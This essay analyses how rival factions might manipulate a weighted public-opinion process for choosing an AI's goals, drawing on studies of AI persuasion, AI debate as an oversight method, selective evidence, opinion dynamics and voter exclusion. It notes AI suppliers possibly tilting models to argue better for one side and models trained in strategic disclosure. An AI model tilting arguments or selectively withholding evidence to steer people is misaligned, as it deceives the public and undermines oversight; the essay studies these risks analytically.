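People dislike the idea of AI campaigning. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants judged contact by an AI less acceptable than contact by a human, and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it. AI did clearly worse on every measure except one of the six, willingness to take part. People may therefore talk to a chatbot they disapprove of, especially if they are paid to.

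A responsiveness rule could make it even harder to turn down a conversation. Someone who turns down every conversation looks much like a dogmatist, so people who want to keep a high weight might feel they have to listen.

Telling people they are talking to an AI does little to make it less persuasive. In a study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it claimed to be human or said it was an AI. Warning people about how chatbots can be used to persuade them seems to work much better. In Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, some participants first read a short note saying that developers or users can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. Over two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the note reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%. Also telling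 them which side the chatbot would argue for had no clear additional effect.

A reduction of that size in the experiments with debaters would have cut AI's effect from 12.9 points to 6.7, below the debaters' 8.3. The result comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and a warning may work less well after people have seen it many times. Orchinik and Rand also leave open whether the warning makes people more discerning or just harder to persuade. If it makes them resist good arguments too, it would slow every faction, including the one with the best case, and the people who took the warning most seriously could look less responsive to reasons.

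### Who gains from persuasive AI?

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could shift toward whoever can afford to deploy the best systems, or toward the companies that supply them. If the systems become cheap and widely available, they could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. The likelihood of each outcome depends partly on the size of the audience.

Extra money helps a faction less when there are only 20,000 people to talk to. Once it has reached them all, it can only spend more on better software or more of their time. The software might not cost much. At Prolific prices, collecting the 56,283 conversations for the reward model would cost about $135,000, compared with the $10.4 million each faction spent in the earlier example. People's time is much scarcer, especially in the last week before the snapshot. If people listen to anyone who pays them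 a reasonable amount, the poorer faction can still make its case to everyone. If they have time for only one conversation and choose the highest offer, the richer faction gets every conversation, and the contest resembles the one in which the higher spender wins each person outright.

Companies that supply AI models have an advantage that doesn't depend on the size of the audience. They could refuse to let their models argue for one side, which would tilt the contest even if every faction had equal access. There is little sign of such refusals on ordinary political questions. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the models agreed to argue their assigned position in every conversation of the first experiment and all but one of the second.

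A supplier could also tilt the contest less visibly, by having its model argue better for one side than the other. In the second of those experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8. If one model argued as well as Claude for faction A but only as well as Grok for faction B, the 6.9-point difference per open person would amount to 1.4 points in the aggregate with equal weights, and 3.8 if open people counted five times as much. Such a tilt might be accidental. All four models in that experiment moved people further toward liberal positions than conservative ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models or the audiences caused this, because each participant heard only the side they had initially disagreed with.

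The company supplying the AI persuaders might also be building the AI whose goals the aggregate will set. It would then have a much larger stake in the result than it has in the minimum wage. Factions can run free models without the supplier's permission, which limits the supplier's power, but they may have to accept a weaker persuader.

Cheap AI helps small groups most when the audience is small. An organisation with $50,000 would go unnoticed in a presidential election, but it could pay for one conversation with each of the 20,000 open people. A richer rival could do the same, so whether cheap AI evens out the contest depends on what happens when both sides use it.

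### AI on both sides

No published experiment seems to have measured this for political opinions. In all the studies above, each conversation had only one persuader. In AI debate experiments, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, but mainly to test whether the judge picks the correct one. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), an AI persuader encourages a person to do something while a second AI offers counter-arguments. But the second AI isn't a real rival, because it is designed to come round to the persuader's view so that the person will conform.

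An increase from 12 claims to 37, about three times as many, went with a gain of 4.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found a close fit between persuasion and the *logarithm* of the number of claims, so each further tripling should add about the same amount. If two rival chatbots talk to the same undecided person and their effects simply subtract, a rough guess is that the one making three times as many claims finishes 4.2 points ahead, whether the numbers are 12 and 36 or 100 and 300.

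Only the ratio between the factions matters here, as in the proportional contest, so making AI cheaper for everyone would not help the poorer side. But the richer side gains much less. With a three-to-one advantage, an undecided person ends up at about 54% support for faction A, compared with 75% in the proportional contest. With weights of 5, the aggregate would be 0.48, compared with 0.46 if both factions made the same number of claims. With equal weights, the figures would be 0.43 and 0.42.

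This guess applies to one conversation with each chatbot, and a faction that could pay for many more conversations might do better. But nobody can take in 300 claims in a quarter of an hour. Once both chatbots make as many claims as a person can absorb, the richer faction's advantage should shrink toward zero.

Two persuaders might also interfere with each other, so that their combined effect isn't simply one's effect minus the other's. The poorer faction's chatbot could tell people that the richer faction's chatbot had instructions to persuade them and was leaving things out, a warning close to the one Orchinik and Rand gave their participants. If that halved the richer faction's effect, a single conversation with each open person could offset a great deal of spending by the richer faction, provided the person was willing to hear from both.

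## Do arguments favour the better case or the better-supplied one?

A faction with a weak case would mostly waste its money on people like Ana, who rarely fell for a bad argument. A defender of the weighting can add that the faction's rival has a strong motive to tell people what the faction left out. The weighting would then give extra weight to the people who are hardest to mislead with money.

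### Why rivals might bring out the facts

Even a faction with no rival can find it hard to hide unfavourable evidence. Suppose a faction holds an independent report that rates its plan from one to five, and everybody knows the report exists. A faction with a five will publish it. People then infer that an unpublished rating is a four at best, so a faction with a four publishes too, to avoid looking worse than it is. The same reasoning applies to a three and then a two, so everyone can tell that a rating still unpublished is a one.

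This works only if listeners know what the faction wants and what it could have shown them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that when listeners are unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between interested parties is generally not enough to protect them. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the need for listeners to be sophisticated, because someone always gains by revealing the truth. Two factions pulling the same aggregate in opposite directions have almost completely opposed interests, which helps the defender's case.

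More rivalry doesn't always produce more information, though. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If both companies let patients find out whether their drugs will work, each sells to 34% of patients. If neither does, each sells to 25%. If only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. So each company sells more by withholding the information, whatever the other does.

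The problem disappears if each company can also test the other's drug, since each would want to expose its rival. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition can't reduce information if each party alone could produce as much of it as all of them together. Factions may come close to meeting this condition because they can usually investigate each other's claims, but a small faction that can't afford the research doesn't.

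The model also assumes that information costs nothing to produce and that nobody can drown out a rival by sending lots of useless messages. But producing information and drowning out rivals are two of the main things a richer faction could spend its money on. The model further assumes that the parties all speak at once. If they take turns, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking a reply that leaves it worse off.

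The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar case without the mathematics. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, he calls reasoned debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for the side that is right. Violence, rhetoric and well-made documentaries work equally well for either side, so a good cause that relies on them wins only by luck. Alexander hopes that the people most willing to debate, and most likely to recognise the truth, have more influence than their numbers suggest. The responsiveness weight would give such people extra influence by rule.

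Alexander says that debate has this property under ideal conditions, "which may or may not ever happen in real life". His minimum standards include two people who have chosen to be there, respect each other, and accept that the other might convince them. A faction's chatbot fails the last standard, since nothing a listener says will change what the faction wants. He also thinks debate is slow and wins only partial victories, which makes it a poor fit for a contest with a snapshot date.

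### AI debate as a test

The AI debate experiments mentioned earlier test something close to Alexander's claim. Researchers run them to see whether debate could help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the AI debaters could read a science-fiction story but the judge could not. The judge had to choose between the right answer to a question about the story and a tempting wrong one. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

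Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 78% with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases, and 88% with two AI debaters. Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, for example by having them draft several arguments and send the most convincing. With AI judges, greater persuasiveness raised accuracy when two systems debated and lowered it when one advised alone.

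But the debates used to measure accuracy matched a model against a copy of itself, with the same word limit, which resembles a contest between equally rich factions. Khan and colleagues find that debaters earn a higher Elo rating when arguing for the correct answer. On this scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A large enough gap in skill could outweigh the advantage of being right. If, to use invented numbers, being right is worth 100 points and the faction in the wrong has a debater 200 points stronger, the faction in the right wins only 36% of the time.

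Later experiments give mixed results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a one-sided adviser it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a larger gain for human judges, from 41.3% to 57.6%. For weaker AI judges, the effects ranged from significant improvements to declines. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier tests in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains over one-sided advice than the tests that hid a story from the judge. Debate may help most when the judge lacks decisive evidence that a debater can quote.

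*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that some researchers also dispute whether one-sided advice is a fair comparison. The comparison seems fair enough for factions, which argue for their side whether or not it is right.

A bigger limitation is that nearly all of these questions had known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect in its title using subjective questions, on which nobody can measure a judge's accuracy. If two factions used the same model to argue about an AI's goals, the faction the model agreed with would probably have an advantage, which might be unrelated to who was right.

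### How true evidence can mislead

A faction can also mislead careful people without saying anything false. In 1954 the American tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy. In the model, scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one and report every result honestly. Policy makers hear from some of the scientists and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A propagandist reads all the results and passes on to the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

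In many of the simulations, the scientists agreed on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though nobody had faked or suppressed any studies.

A small example shows how this happens. Twenty labs each give a new drug to ten patients. The old drug works half the time, and people know that the new one works either 55% or 45% of the time. In fact it is 55%. A listener starts out sceptical, giving the new drug a 25% chance of being the better one, which is the average starting belief in the model. Each success multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by 0.55/0.45, and each failure divides them by the same number. Only the difference between successes and failures matters:

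odds = (1/3) × (11/9)^(successes − failures)

Suppose the labs get a fairly typical set of results, 110 successes and 90 failures. In ten studies the drug works more often than it fails (68 successes and 32 failures altogether), and five are tied. The propagandist shares only the other five, in which the drug fails more often than it works (17 successes and 33 failures altogether).

| What the listener counts | Successes minus failures | Belief that the new drug is better |
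|---|---|---|
| All twenty studies | +20 | 95% |
| The propagandist's five | −16 | 1% |
| The propagandist's five, plus reports from ten typical labs | −6 | 9% |
| The same, but counting no study twice | +2 | 33% |
| The propagandist's five, plus a rival's ten favourable studies | +20 | 95% |
| The same, but counting the propagandist's five three times | −12 | 3% |

A listener who hears directly from half of the labs still ends up more wrong than before, partly because the listener counts some studies twice, once from the lab and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues allowed this double counting to represent the effect of repetition. When they removed it, the propagandist became weaker but the results were otherwise similar.

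The last two rows bear on the dispute. A rival who shares the ten favourable studies completely cancels the propagandist's effect, as the defender predicts. The five tied studies make no difference. But if the propagandist has three times the resources and uses them to repeat the same five studies, and the listener mistakes the repeats for new evidence, the listener's belief falls to 3%.

More studies don't necessarily help. If there were a hundred labs and the listener still heard from ten, the propagandist would have about 25 misleading studies to share instead of five. Larger studies help much more, because fewer of them mislead by chance. If two labs had treated a hundred patients each, the propagandist would have a misleading study to share only about a quarter of the time, and would lower the listener's belief about a tenth as much on average.

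A faction can also pay for its own studies and publish only the ones it likes. Weatherall and colleagues find that this works best when the money is split into the smallest possible studies. In the example, a faction could treat about 45 patients, count each as a separate study and report only the failures. Those roughly twenty failures would cancel the honest evidence from all 200 patients in the labs. More money always helps with this method, whereas even a poor faction can afford to share other people's studies.

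Balanced coverage also performs badly in the model. A journalist trying to be fair might report one study from each side. In the example, a favourable study has on average 3.6 more successes than failures, and an unfavourable one has 3.2 more failures than successes, so the pair averages only 0.4 more successes than failures. Two studies picked at random would average 2 more. People still reach the truth under balanced coverage, but about five times more slowly than with randomly picked studies.

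Suppose faction A's position is that the new drug is worse, and the twenty open people in the hundred-person example reason like this listener. If they see all the studies, the aggregate support for A is 0.33 with equal weights and 0.21 with weights of 5. If they see only the five studies that A selects, it is 0.52 with equal weights and 0.73 with weights of 5. Selection alone therefore raises support for A by 19 percentage points under equal weights and 52 under the responsiveness weights, even though A has said nothing false.

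### Knowing what is missing

The listeners in this model are rational in a limited sense, in that they apply Bayes' rule correctly to each study but treat the studies they see as a fair sample. A listener who knew that there were twenty labs, and that the propagandist shared every unfavourable result, could infer that the other fifteen results were not unfavourable. Five unfavourable results out of twenty is about what one would expect if the new drug were better. If it were worse, there should have been about ten. The fifteen missing studies are therefore evidence for the drug, and this listener's belief that it is better should rise from 25% to 84%. If a listener sees the same five studies but knows nothing about the other fifteen, that belief falls from 25% to 1%.

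This repeats the reasoning about the hidden report and explains why Milgrom and Roberts stress what listeners know so heavily. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers might learn to allow for filtered evidence. But they warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can lead to lasting polarisation.

Even listeners who know exactly how a faction produces its evidence are not completely safe. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) summarises a theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which the persuader announces in advance what test it will run and then has to report the result. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that a plan is good, and they support it only if they think that chance is at least 50%. Nobody would support the plan without a test, and a perfectly accurate test would win their support 30% of the time.

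The faction can do better by designing a test that every good plan passes and that three in seven bad plans also pass. The plan then passes 60% of the time, and people who see it pass rightly think there is a 50% chance that it is good. This doubles the faction's support compared with an accurate test, even though everyone knows how the test works.

A faction gains nothing from designing the test, however, if the rule averages people's degrees of belief. The plan passes 60% of the time, and people's belief is 50% when it passes and 0% when it fails, so their average belief is 0.6 × 50%, or 30%, which is where it started. For a Bayesian who knows how the test works, the average belief over the possible results always equals the starting belief. Designing the test helps a faction only if people count as supporters once their belief reaches a threshold, as when they have to answer yes or no.

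Cheng and You also trained AI models to choose what to reveal in this strategic way, and even a small one became much better at it. The audiences in that training were other AI models, so it is unclear how well the skill would carry over to people.

### When opposing messages cancel

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied what happens when people hear both sides of an issue. They gave adults and students different mixtures of arguments about limits on urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it. Competition between arguments changed their influence but did not eliminate it.

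That is encouraging for a poorer faction with a good case, since repetition is one of the easiest things to buy. But in this kind of experiment, a strong argument means one that people find convincing. The AI conversations described earlier suggest that people can find inaccurate claims nearly as convincing as accurate ones, so the stronger argument could easily be the false one.

The timing of messages also affects their influence. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who processed the information more deliberately had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier messages.

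This complicates the advice that a faction should save its effort for the end. Late messages should work best on ordinary people, but a good responsiveness test might give the most weight to deliberate thinkers, and with them speaking first could matter more. A rich faction can do both, while a poor one has to guess which kind of person has the most weight. If it guesses wrong, those people may never consider its arguments on equal terms with its rival's.

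### The cost of refusing to be persuaded

Some people protect themselves from skilled persuaders by refusing to let arguments change their minds. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's books, which rewrote ancient history. He found Velikovsky obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks who were almost as convincing but whose theories contradicted one another. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what the professors said and ignore further arguments.

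Alexander argues that this is the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to you as true ones, then being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is true. He still trusts his own judgement on most subjects, but he thinks most people would be right to use this defence much more widely, because nearly any politician or swindler could out-argue them.

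The weighting can penalise people for recognising the limits of their own judgement. Suppose Dana takes the same test as Ana and Ben, but on a subject she knows little about and with arguments written by professionals. She realises that she can't tell the good arguments from the bad, so she sensibly keeps her view every time. She scores zero, as Carla did, and Ben scored one, so the rule would give Dana less weight than Ben, even though he is easily fooled.

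A tester could avoid this by using only subjects that people understand well. Dana might then do as well as Ana and earn a high weight. But if she can't judge the contested question, she may stop listening once the factions start to argue about it. The factions then couldn't change her view, but the rule would give extra influence to whatever she already thought. If the organisers tested her again during the campaign, her weight would fall.

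The defender can reply that a society choosing goals for a powerful AI might badly want to hear from people who never learn this kind of helplessness. Alexander is glad such people exist, because only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. But he also thinks they are more likely to become terrorists or to fall for quack medicine. A test that only counted changes of mind would give extra weight to the people who discover such errors, but also to the terrorists and the believers in quack medicine.

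### When each side is right

The defender is right about people who hear from both factions, notice when an argument is a repeat, and can check what the factions tell them. In the drug example, such people reach 95% no matter how much one faction outspends the other. The critic is right about people who hear from only one faction and don't know what it has left out, however carefully they reason.

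Suppose that faction A, which says the new drug is worse, shows its five studies to all twenty of the open people. Faction B has the better case but less money, and shows its ten studies to as many of the same people as it can. To bring the aggregate below one half, B has to reach two of the twenty with equal weights, and nine with weights of 5. A small budget could cover reaching nine people, unless A has paid for all of the open people's time before the snapshot.

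Clinical trials also suit the defender unusually well. People can find out how many labs ran a trial and ask about any that are missing. Some parts of a dispute about an AI's goals are like that. How much an AI should care about fish depends in part on whether fish feel pain, and if a faction quotes only some of the studies on that question, its rival can correct it. The answer also depends on how much a fish's pain matters compared with a person's. A rival can counter a faction's arguments about that, but nobody has a list of all the good arguments, so a listener can't work out how many are missing.

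## What else could factions do besides argue?

A faction could also change the aggregate by making its converts harder to win back, changing how easily people follow one another, or trying to lower the weights of its rival's supporters. The research on these tactics deals with ordinary majorities and unweighted averages, so applying it to responsiveness weights is inference, and the calculations that use weights are new.

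### Moving opinion out of a rival's reach

A faction that wins people over just before the rule runs doesn't need to keep their support if the rule runs only once. But if it runs again every few years, a rival will try to win them back. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models such a repeated contest, in which elites need majority support for their policies and can pay to change public opinion.

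He starts with a single elite. In each period, circumstances determine which of two policies it wants. It gains a benefit H if it can enact that policy, which requires the support of at least half the public. Shifting public support has a cost, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. The largest shift worth paying for, Δ, is the one that costs exactly as much as the policy is worth:

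c(Δ) = H

Suppose H is 1 and shifting support by x costs 25x² (the numbers are invented). Then Δ is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. In the last period, an elite that wants the first policy does nothing if at least half the public already supports it. It also does nothing if support is below 30%, because reaching half would cost too much. If support is between 30% and 50%, the elite raises it to exactly 50%.

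In earlier periods the elite doesn't know which policy it will want next. If 70% of people support the first policy and the elite later wants the second, it will have to shift opinion by 20 points. If opinion is evenly split, it can get either policy with very little persuasion. A single elite therefore either leaves opinion alone or moves it toward an even split. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull" and finds that it moves opinion faster when persuasion is cheaper.

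But the pull toward an even split depends on the elite's aims changing. A faction that always wants the same result has no use for an even split, so factions fit the second version of the model better. In that version, two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, and an even split is dangerous because the rival can exploit it with no effort. The elite in power may instead push support to ½ + Δ or ½ − Δ, where the effort of overturning the majority would cancel out everything the rival stood to gain. Kunievsky calls these positions "semi-locks".

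With the numbers above, the semi-locks are at 30% and 70%. Say faction A always wants the first policy and has 60% support. If A does nothing, faction B can pay 0.25 to bring support down to 50% and then enact its own policy. If A pays 0.25 to raise support to 70%, B would have to pay 1 for a policy worth 1, so it would gain nothing by trying.

Lower persuasion costs can remove this protection. If the cost falls to 5x² for both factions, the semi-lock moves from 70% to 95%. If it falls below 4x², there is no semi-lock, and B would find it worthwhile to overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, low costs for both elites lead to an even split because neither can deter the other.

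In the model, both elites have the same persuasion costs, but factions' costs could differ a lot. If only A's cost fell to 5x², the semi-lock would stay at 70%, because its position depends on B's cost. Moving from an even split to 70% would then cost A 0.2 instead of 1. A faction with lower persuasion costs could use that advantage to build a majority too large for its rival to overturn.

Kunievsky's model gives everyone equal weight. Under a weighted majority rule, the outcome depends on the share of the weight that supports a policy. In the hundred-person example, converting an open person with weight 5 shifts that share 2.78 times as far as it would under equal weights, so the same shift takes 36% as many converts. If the cost rises with the square of the number of converts, it falls from 25x² to about 3.2x², which is too low for any semi-lock. This calculation ignores the settled people,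 who limit how far either faction can shift the share. The weighting would make a majority cheaper to win and to overturn.

The semi-locks also depend on majority rule. If the rule uses the average itself, B gains something from every point it wins back, so it never reaches a position where it should give up.

The assumption that opinion stays where an elite puts it is more doubtful. In the longest follow-up of AI conversations, only 14% of the effect remained after five to ten months. If A's ten-point gain faded that much, A's support would fall back to 61.4%, and B could overturn A's majority for about 0.3. The preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale, even with widespread use of AI. If so, existing majorities would be fairly safe, but factions would struggle to build new ones large enough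 to discourage a rival.

### Converts who stop listening

A faction could instead try to make its converts harder to persuade. It could tell them that the rival's chatbots leave things out, encourage them to ignore the rival's messages, or surround them with people who agree with them. This may not be hard, since a short warning roughly halved the effect of AI persuasion in the experiments described earlier.

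People who stop listening should do badly on the next responsiveness test, which is a problem for the faction. Its ideal convert is someone like Tony, who would keep a high weight after a test on many subjects and still ignore the rival on the question that matters.

Suppose A has won twelve of the twenty open people, which gives it 92 of the 180 units of weight, or 51%. If it hardens all twelve and nobody tests them again, it keeps that 51% whatever B does. If a new test cuts their weights from 5 to 1, A's share falls to 33%. In that case, A would do better to leave them open only if it expected to keep at least six of them.

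Retesting people would therefore discourage hardening mainly in factions that expect to win the argument. A faction that expects to lose, because its case is weak or its budget is small, could reasonably prefer a dependable supporter with weight 1 to an unreliable one with weight 5.

### Making people easier or harder to influence

Factions could also change the result by altering how much people influence each other. Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion*, study this using a model based on the work of Friedkin and Johnsen. Each person has a fixed starting view and a resistance α between 0 and 1, and repeatedly updates their opinion:

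new opinion = α × own starting view + (1 − α) × average opinion of their contacts

A person with a resistance of 1 never changes their opinion, while someone with a resistance of 0 copies the people around them. Opinions eventually settle, and the problem is to set the resistances so that the average final opinion is as high or as low as possible.

If the resistances can take any value, the best strategy is simply to make the person with the most extreme view fully resistant and everybody else fully compliant, as Abebe, Chan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search*. Everyone then ends up agreeing with the extremist, as long as the network is connected.

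In one of the 2018 paper's examples, three people all know each other. The first fully supports a position, the other two fully oppose it, and all three have a resistance of 0.1. Left alone, they settle at an average support of 33%. Without any new arguments or changes to their starting views, making the first person fully resistant raises the average to 88%, and then cutting the others' resistance to 0.001 raises it to 99.9%.

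Taking weight away from dogmatists removes their own votes but not their influence on other people. A test should give the first person a low weight, since nothing changes their mind. But if the first person has weight 1 and the other two each have weight 5, the aggregate after the first change is still 83%, instead of 88%. Even if the first person has no weight, it is 82%, because the other two have mostly adopted their view.

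The followers' weights matter more. If the test favours people who are easily swayed, as Ben is, a faction could gain by making people more compliant. They would follow its spokesman more closely and also be given more weight.

Sometimes a faction gains more by changing someone's view than by changing how resistant people are. In another example from the 2018 paper, one central person is connected to many others. If that person has the view a faction wants but gives in easily to everyone else, making them resistant can win over nearly the whole network, while changing the starting view of one of the others gains about one supporter. But if the central person is already fully resistant and holds the opposite view, changing people's resistance achieves nothing, while changing that one person's view would win everybody.

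These models give a faction far more control than it would have in practice. Abebe and colleagues applied theirs to 548 Twitter users discussing elections in Delhi, whose starting opinions averaged 0.63. Their algorithm could bring the average as low as 0.21 or as high as 0.66 by choosing everyone's resistance. But they had drawn the resistances at random rather than measured them, and a real faction could hardly change the resistance of hundreds of people at will. The opinions users expressed by the end averaged 0.67, slightly above the model's maximum. The later paper also corrects a mathematical error in the method behind these figures.

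If a faction can change only a limited number of people, finding the best ones to change is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently on every large network. Approximate methods may still be good enough to do damage. *Countering Election Sway* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2025) asks whether someone could reverse a 50.1% to 49.9% result by changing only people's resistance to persuasion. Even approximating the best choice is hard in general, but in many of the paper's tests on real data, changing a small fraction of people was enough to shift the outcome significantly. The paper assumes that the manipulator knows the whole network and how opinions spread through it.

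*Rewiring the Majority* (2026) focuses on the median opinion because it shows which side has the majority, whereas shifting the average may leave most people's positions unchanged. A faction's best targets therefore depend on whether the rule uses an average or a threshold.

### Excluding people instead of courting them

The theory that parties court swing voters assumes that parties can't stop those voters from voting. Robinson and Torvik (2009), in *The Real Swing Voter's Curse*, drop this assumption. Their model has three equally large groups of voters: the government's supporters, the opposition's supporters and swing voters. A promised favour wins λ times as many votes among swing voters as among the others, so in a free election both parties promise favours only to swing voters. The government can also use force, at a cost C, to keep one group from voting.

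Excluding swing voters has two effects. The parties no longer have to compete for the people who respond most to favours, which saves money. But there are also fewer voters left, so each remaining vote is more likely to matter, and the parties compete harder for it. The saving is larger only if λ is above 2, and exclusion pays if

C < (λ − 2) / (4φλ)

where φ is higher when the national mood is less likely to shift unpredictably before the election. The government's chance of winning is one half with or without the exclusion. It gains because it has to give away less to win.

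Sometimes the government would do better to exclude the opposition's core supporters, which improves its chance of winning. It is more likely to exclude swing voters instead when they respond strongly to favours and the opposition's supporters aren't very loyal.

Robinson and Torvik think this happened in Zimbabwe. In the 1980 election campaign, allegations of intimidation were more frequent where both liberation parties had a following than where people were highly committed to one party. In a later by-election in Bikita West, a district the opposition had narrowly won, government militias beat people up and confiscated the identity cards they needed to vote. These cases fit the model, but they don't show that the militias were targeting swing voters in particular, since a close district also contains many committed opponents.

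The weighting would strengthen this incentive. If each swing vote counted w times, wλ would replace λ throughout the model. Suppose swing voters are one and a half times as responsive to favours as everyone else, so λ is 1.5. With equal votes, the government wouldn't gain from excluding them even if doing so were free, because λ is below 2. With a weight of 5, wλ is 7.5, and the government would gain up to 0.18/φ by excluding them, or up to 0.27/φ by letting them vote but removing their extra weight.

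A faction could do that without police by discrediting its rival's heavily weighted sympathisers, claiming that they don't respond to reasons. Suppose again that A has twelve open supporters and 51% of the weight. If B gets the organisers to cut the weight of one open supporter from 5 to 1, A's share drops by 1.1 points to exactly 50%, so A loses its majority. Converting that person to B's side would have lowered A's share by 2.8 points, but B may already have failed to persuade them, and discrediting them might take only a complaint. B would have much less reason to target A's settled supporters, since removing one of them altogether would lower A's share by only 0.3 points.

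Complaints like this would be easy to produce. B could send A's supporters a long series of weak arguments and record how often they refused to change their minds. B would gain any supporters who gave in, and the rest would look dogmatic. Carla and Dana, who both had good reasons for not changing their minds, would be vulnerable. The organisers could reject complaints based on bad arguments, but only if they could tell which arguments were bad.

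The faction that finds persuasion more expensive may gain the most from discrediting open people. In the earlier example, each side valued the whole aggregate at $100 million, and A could persuade people at a third of B's cost. If B discredited all twenty open people, whether or not their weights had been scaled up, A's expected result would drop by 12.4 points and each faction would spend $6.7 million less on persuasion. Overall, B would gain about $19 million and A would lose about $6 million. A would therefore have a reason to defend the open people's weights, including those of people who disagreed with it.

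### Loyal followers under equal weights

Equal weighting avoids this problem, because nobody can reduce the weight of a person's vote by calling them a dogmatist. But factions can exploit it too, since a supporter who will never reconsider counts just as much as one who might. This gives a faction an incentive to bring up children to share its views, or to recruit followers and keep them away from its opponents. Kunievsky lists schooling among the ways governments shape people's preferences.

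Suppose the twenty open people are evenly split and faction A adds ten new members to the hundred. It can raise them never to reconsider their views, or to be as open as the twenty, in which case some will leave the faction. The table shows A's share of the total.

| A's ten new members | Equal weights | Open people have weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| Never reconsider | 47.3% | 48.4% |
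| Open, and half stay with A | 42.7% | 46.5% |
| Open, and three-quarters stay with A | 45.0% | 52.0% |

Under equal weights, A always does at least as well by raising members who never reconsider, because openness can only lose it votes. Under the weighting, A does better with open members if it expects to keep more than about 59% of them. This incentive is an advantage of the weighting, but it disappears if A can hide its members' loyalty from the test. The weighting also does little to discourage a faction from raising members who never reconsider if it expects most of its open members to leave.

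Loyal followers can influence other people too. In *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, Galam and Jacobs (2007) model a population that repeatedly splits into random groups of three. Most people adopt their group's majority view, but some, called inflexibles, never change their view. If only one side has inflexibles and they make up more than about 17% of the population, that side eventually wins everyone over, however few other supporters it starts with.

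If both sides have equal numbers of inflexibles, the initial majority wins again, unless each side's inflexibles exceed 25% of the population, in which case the population ends up evenly divided. A small lead in inflexibles can upset this balance. If B has 15%, A needs only about 20.5% to be sure of an eventual majority. Both factions therefore have a reason to keep producing inflexibles.

*The building up of individual inflexibility in opinion dynamics* (2012) models a debate in which people's conviction can strengthen or weaken, which may be more realistic than assuming that some people stay inflexible forever. Under some settings, a tiny inflexible minority can still win over the majority.

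Giving inflexible people less weight does little to stop them once they have changed enough other people's minds. In one of Galam and Jacobs' examples, opinion A starts with 20% of the population, all of them inflexible, and reaches a majority in the fifteenth round. If inflexible people had a weight of 1 and everyone else had a weight of 5, A would start with under 5% of the weight but would still reach a majority of the weight in the sixteenth round. However, the model assumes that everyone else adopts whichever view is more common in a group of three, and a good responsiveness test wouldn't give people a high weight for doing that.

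## Would extrapolating people's values remove the incentive?

Every tactic so far changes what people think or how they behave before the snapshot. Extrapolation would then carry their thinking further, and if that erased the effects of a campaign, factions would have no reason to run one. Extrapolation probably would erase the effects of campaigns that only spread factual mistakes. It is much less certain to undo changes to people's values, and it wouldn't correct the weights if the rule still estimates them from how people behave today.

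### Yudkowsky's argument against fighting

Yudkowsky argues that people alive today would have little reason to fight over an AI's starting rules if nobody could ask for special treatment. Anyone may advise him on what the AI should do, but he will delete the adviser's own name before considering the advice. Advisers who can't ask to own the world have no reason to want anyone else to own it, so they have to recommend a general policy.

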